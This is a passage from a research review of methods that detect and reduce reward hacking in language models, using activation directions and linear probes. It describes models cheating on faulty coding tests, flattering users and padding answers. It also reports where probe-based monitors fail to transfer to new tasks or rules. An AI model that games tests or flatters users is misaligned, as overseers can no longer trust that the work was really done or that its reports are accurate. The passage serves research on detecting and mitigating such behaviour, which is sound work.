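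Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, addressed this problem in Qwen 3.5 27B. They gave the model coding tasks with deliberately faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and a judge model labelled the sentences in which Qwen hacked or declined to. The directions for hacking and for declining were partly alike, with a cosine of 0.35. The researchers suggest this is because both occur when the model has reached a decision and is about to finish. They subtracted one direction from the other to remove what the two had in common.

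They then limited how far the hidden state could move along the resulting direction:

new h = h − max(0, u·h − limit) × u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1. If the score u·h is above the limit, the formula lowers it to the limit; otherwise nothing changes. Capping the score this way reduced reward hacking with little loss in the model's abilities, and steering vectors from the coding tasks also reduced it in tasks without code. This is a causal effect on new tasks, which has not been shown for any of the legality probes, but the result comes from a single model and 103 recorded attempts.

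Transfer between kinds of reward hacking is also limited. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained detectors for three kinds: flattering the user, padding answers and cheating on code. The detectors transferred reasonably well between flattery and padding, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and cheating on code. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* divides misaligned behaviour into 18 indicators and looks for each with linear probes, instead of relying on one general signal.

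A shortcut resembles an illegal move because both may reach the goal in a way that doesn't count. Whether an action is a shortcut can also depend on the instructions, which allows a rule swap:

| | "Fix the program, leave the tests alone" | "Fix the tests, leave the program alone" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the program | allowed | not allowed |
| Edit the tests | not allowed | allowed |

A probe that only detects edits to tests would give the same score in both columns, while one that detects a breach of the instructions would not.

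Illegal chess moves differ from reward hacking in several ways. An illegal move has no effect in the game, but a model that edits the tests does make them pass. A program can decide whether a move is legal, whereas the label "reward hacking" often depends on what somebody intended and on how a judge reads the transcript. Most illegal moves are mistakes, while reward hacking brings an advantage and often involves signs of deception.

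A direction for cheating might not respond to forbidden actions that don't benefit the model, such as opening the wrong personnel file by accident. It might also respond to a bluff in poker, which is deceptive but allowed. If it responded to the accidentally opened file but not to the bluff, that would be good evidence that it represents permission as well as cheating.

### The results side by side

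The table shows each study's result before and after the change. The rows use different measures, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable.

| Study | What was held out or changed | Starting point | After the change | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noël | Descriptions of testing and ordinary use | Cosine 0.9995 with the same descriptions | Cosine 0.37 with different ones | A direction depends heavily on the prompts used to build it |
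| Fomin and colleagues | From telling two versions of Qwen apart to warning of unsafe answers | AUROC 1.000 | 0 of 342 unsafe continuations flagged | Perfect separation doesn't make a probe a usable alarm |
| Heo and colleagues | Type of instruction | AUROC 0.74–0.88 on new tasks | AUROC 0.50–0.56 on new types | The probe doesn't carry over to new rules |
| Rocchetti and Ferrara | One probe for nine tasks instead of nine separate ones | Average accuracy 71–76% | Average accuracy 63–72% | Different constraints share only part of their representation |
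| Sadeghi and Becker | Model | The new model's own probe | 81–91% of its advantage over guessing | Directions for truth and sentiment can move between models |
| Goodfire | Data beyond the probes' training set | Direction from simple code examples | Good generalisation, by the company's account | A signal for cheating may extend to new tasks |
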